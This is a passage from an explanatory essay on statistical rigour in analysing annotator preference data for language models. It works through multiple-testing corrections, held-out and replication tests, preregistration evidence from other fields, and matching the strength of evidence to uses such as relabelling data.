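The response with the offer wins 530 of the 1,000 pairs. The z-score is 1.9 and the p-value is 0.058, so the developer doesn't claim an association. Adding the discovery half back in would be legitimate if the tool were label-blind and nobody had used the labels to reword anything. If the win rate there were also 53%, all 2,000 relevant pairs would give a z-score of 2.7 and a p-value of 0.007, but the feature would still fail because that p-value is well above the 0.0016 threshold.

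The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 49.9% to 56.1%, which is consistent with either no preference or a fairly substantial one. The result should be reported as "inconclusive", with the interval, in a table that includes all 32 features. The p-value of 0.058 shouldn't be given extra weight for being close to 0.05. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that conclusions based on labels assigned by models were wrong nearly 70% of the time when the p-value was near 0.05.

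These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If annotators' tastes vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each annotator labelled about ten relevant pairs, the standard error is 17% larger and the z-score falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Collecting more labels from the same 100 people can't reduce the standard error below $10/\sqrt{100}$, or 1 point, so a 53% win rate would have a z-score of at most 3.0.

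New annotators are therefore more useful. The developer can mark the feature without labels, so rather than having annotators label 44,000 random pairs to get 4,400 relevant ones, the developer can send them only pairs in which exactly one response offers help. A follow-up that tests only this feature needs no correction for the other 31. It would take about 2,200 pairs, or 3,000 from 300 new annotators after allowing for their tastes. Planning for 52% would be safer, because the developer chose this feature for its promising result.

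### After the test

For the null run, the developer reverses all the labels of randomly chosen annotators and repeats the analysis. If the 32 features are independent and equally common, at least one reaches a z-score of 1.9 on the held-out half in about 85% of such runs, and at least one reaches 2.7 on the full dataset in about 21%. This confirms that the result for offers of help is unremarkable among 32 candidates.

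Suppose the developer then tests the feature on a second dataset, with different annotators and response-writing models. It contains 3,000 relevant pairs, and the response with the offer wins 52.5% of them. The z-score is again 2.7, but the feature now passes because it is the only hypothesis and the developer specified it before looking at the data. It still passes after the same allowance for annotators' tastes, which lowers the z-score to 2.3. The developer can now report an association in the second dataset and an inconclusive result in the first.

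Findings in other fields often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings. Only 151 (55%) produced a significant result in the original direction, although the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect. That rate may not apply to preference data, but it is a good reason not to treat replication as a formality.

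The developer has claimed only an association and can stop here. They would still need edited responses to support a causal claim, and a trained model to support a claim about training.

Sengupta and colleagues tested one of ExperiGen's hypotheses with an intervention. The agents had found that web forms with a centred layout and a soft shadow got more sign-ups. A large company then randomly assigned half of its page traffic to a version with this design, which produced about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the usual page. Random assignment makes confounding an unlikely explanation. But the new design seems to have combined both changes, so the experiment shows that the design worked but not which change mattered.

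### What preregistration has achieved elsewhere

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had registered its outcomes in advance, while all of the later ones were registered.

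Twelve of those 25 trials also reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one, and the success rate might have stayed close to the earlier 57%. This is good evidence that registration removed the temptation to switch outcomes. It doesn't prove that registration caused the whole drop, because every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed.

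Some psychology journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the study plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 standard papers. Part of the gap probably comes from journals accepting null results, and researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

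Preregistration without advance review seems to achieve less. Preregistered psychology studies tend to have larger samples than similar unregistered ones, but it isn't clear that they report fewer positive results. One reason may be that researchers don't follow their plans closely. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles and found that 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added an unregistered one, and 18% changed the direction of a hypothesis.

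Even registered reports have this problem. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* covered a study of such reports in which the criteria in the papers matched only 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson, the psychologist behind the study, suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small deviations.

A plan for preference data can be easier to enforce, because the developer can register the analysis code and run it unchanged. Mahale's study is a useful model for handling deviations from the plan. Mahale kept a dated, append-only file in which each entry recorded whether Mahale had made the change before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

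Preregistration is feasible in this area. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, fixed its analysis beforehand and reported the opposite of what it had predicted. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that studies using AI agents as participants should also be preregistered, since researchers can stop early, switch outcomes and report selectively in those studies too.

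### Matching the evidence to the use

How much evidence to ask for depends on how much harm a false or missed finding would do. You don't need all nine steps to justify reading a few examples.

| Use | Cost of a false finding | Cost of a missed finding | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead for a person to read | Some wasted reading | A real problem stays hidden | An uncorrected test, with the number of candidates stated |
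| A published claim about annotators | Other people repeat it and build on it | Usually small, since someone can find it later | Held-out test with correction, human marks, another dataset, and edits for any causal wording |
| A decision to relabel or delete data | Damage to good data, and perhaps a new bias | The model learns a bad habit that users discover | All of the above, plus a trial training run with a control |

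A developer can turn such costs into a rough rule. If acting on a real pattern gains $B$ and acting on a false one costs $C$, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the pattern is real exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B + C}$$

If reading examples takes ten minutes and spotting a real problem saves a day's work, a pattern is worth checking when it has at least about a 2% chance of being real. If wrongly relabelling data does ten times as much harm as correctly relabelling it does good, the developer should be at least 91% sure that the new labels are correct before making the change.

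The significance threshold can be looser for a reading list than for relabelling. Suppose eight of the 32 features have a true win rate of 53%, the other 24 have no effect, and each feature is relevant in 1,000 held-out pairs. Testing at 0.05 without correction finds about four of the eight real patterns and one false one, so 76% of the findings are real. That is accurate enough for a reading list but not for relabelling. With a Bonferroni correction, 96% of the findings are real, but the test finds fewer than one of the eight real patterns on average.

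Neither threshold is satisfactory for relabelling with this much data, because missing a real problem is also harmful. Collecting more labels is better than relaxing the threshold. With 4,400 relevant pairs per feature, the corrected test would find six or seven of the eight.

The probability in this rule also has to be the probability that the preference is undesirable and that relabelling improves the trained model. A developer could be 99% sure that offers of help win more often and still have no reason to change a label, because annotators may be right to prefer them. A trial run with a control can test whether relabelling improves the model, and keeping the original labels makes a mistake reversible.

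The method of marking pairs should also depend on the use. *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends using only human annotations when false positives are the main concern, as when claiming a new discovery. When missed effects matter more, or human annotation isn't feasible, it suggests choosing the model carefully and using statistical corrections. For a reading list, a model's marks are usually good enough.

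### Two objections

Some researchers would object that exploration doesn't need error control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts hypothesis-generating work from its framework. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who thought it an "obvious mistake" to concentrate on confirmation at the expense of exploration, and asked how an undetected criminal could be put on trial.

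This is right about exploration, and the procedure leaves the discovery half of the data free for it. But people rarely keep treating exploratory findings as exploratory. A claim like "annotators vote against refusals" reads the same whether it came from a quick search or a careful test, and people will repeat it without the caveats.

Automated tools make this worse because they produce so many findings. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents can generate publishable claims faster than scientists can check them, and suggests using the agents to try to falsify hypotheses instead. At a minimum, a developer who shares an exploratory finding should call it exploratory and say how many candidates the tool considered.

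The other objection, which is largely correct, is that in a very large dataset nearly everything is statistically significant, so effect size and confounding matter more than corrections for multiple testing. With a million relevant pairs, even a win rate of 50.2% would pass a correction for several hundred tests.

For large datasets, it is better to test whether the effect exceeds the smallest one worth acting on. The preregistered study of SAE geometry tested every prediction this way, by comparing a confidence interval with a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the developer in the example had set the threshold at a win rate of 52%. In the second dataset, the interval for offers of help runs from 50.7% to 54.3%, so the association is statistically significant but may be too small to matter. If the true win rate is 53%, showing that it exceeds 52% would take about 19,600 relevant pairs,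 even with only one test.

The objection applies less often than it seems to, because even a large dataset can have few relevant pairs. If a feature separates 0.1% of a million pairs, only 1,000 are relevant, and rare features can be the ones a developer most needs to know about. Looking at effect size doesn't remove the winner's curse either. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

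Confounding is the more serious part of the objection, as the misleading link between "I ask unanimous consent" and Republican speakers shows. But checking for confounders takes much more work than running a statistical test, especially when it requires edited responses and new annotators. Error control helps a developer avoid spending that effort on patterns that arose by chance.
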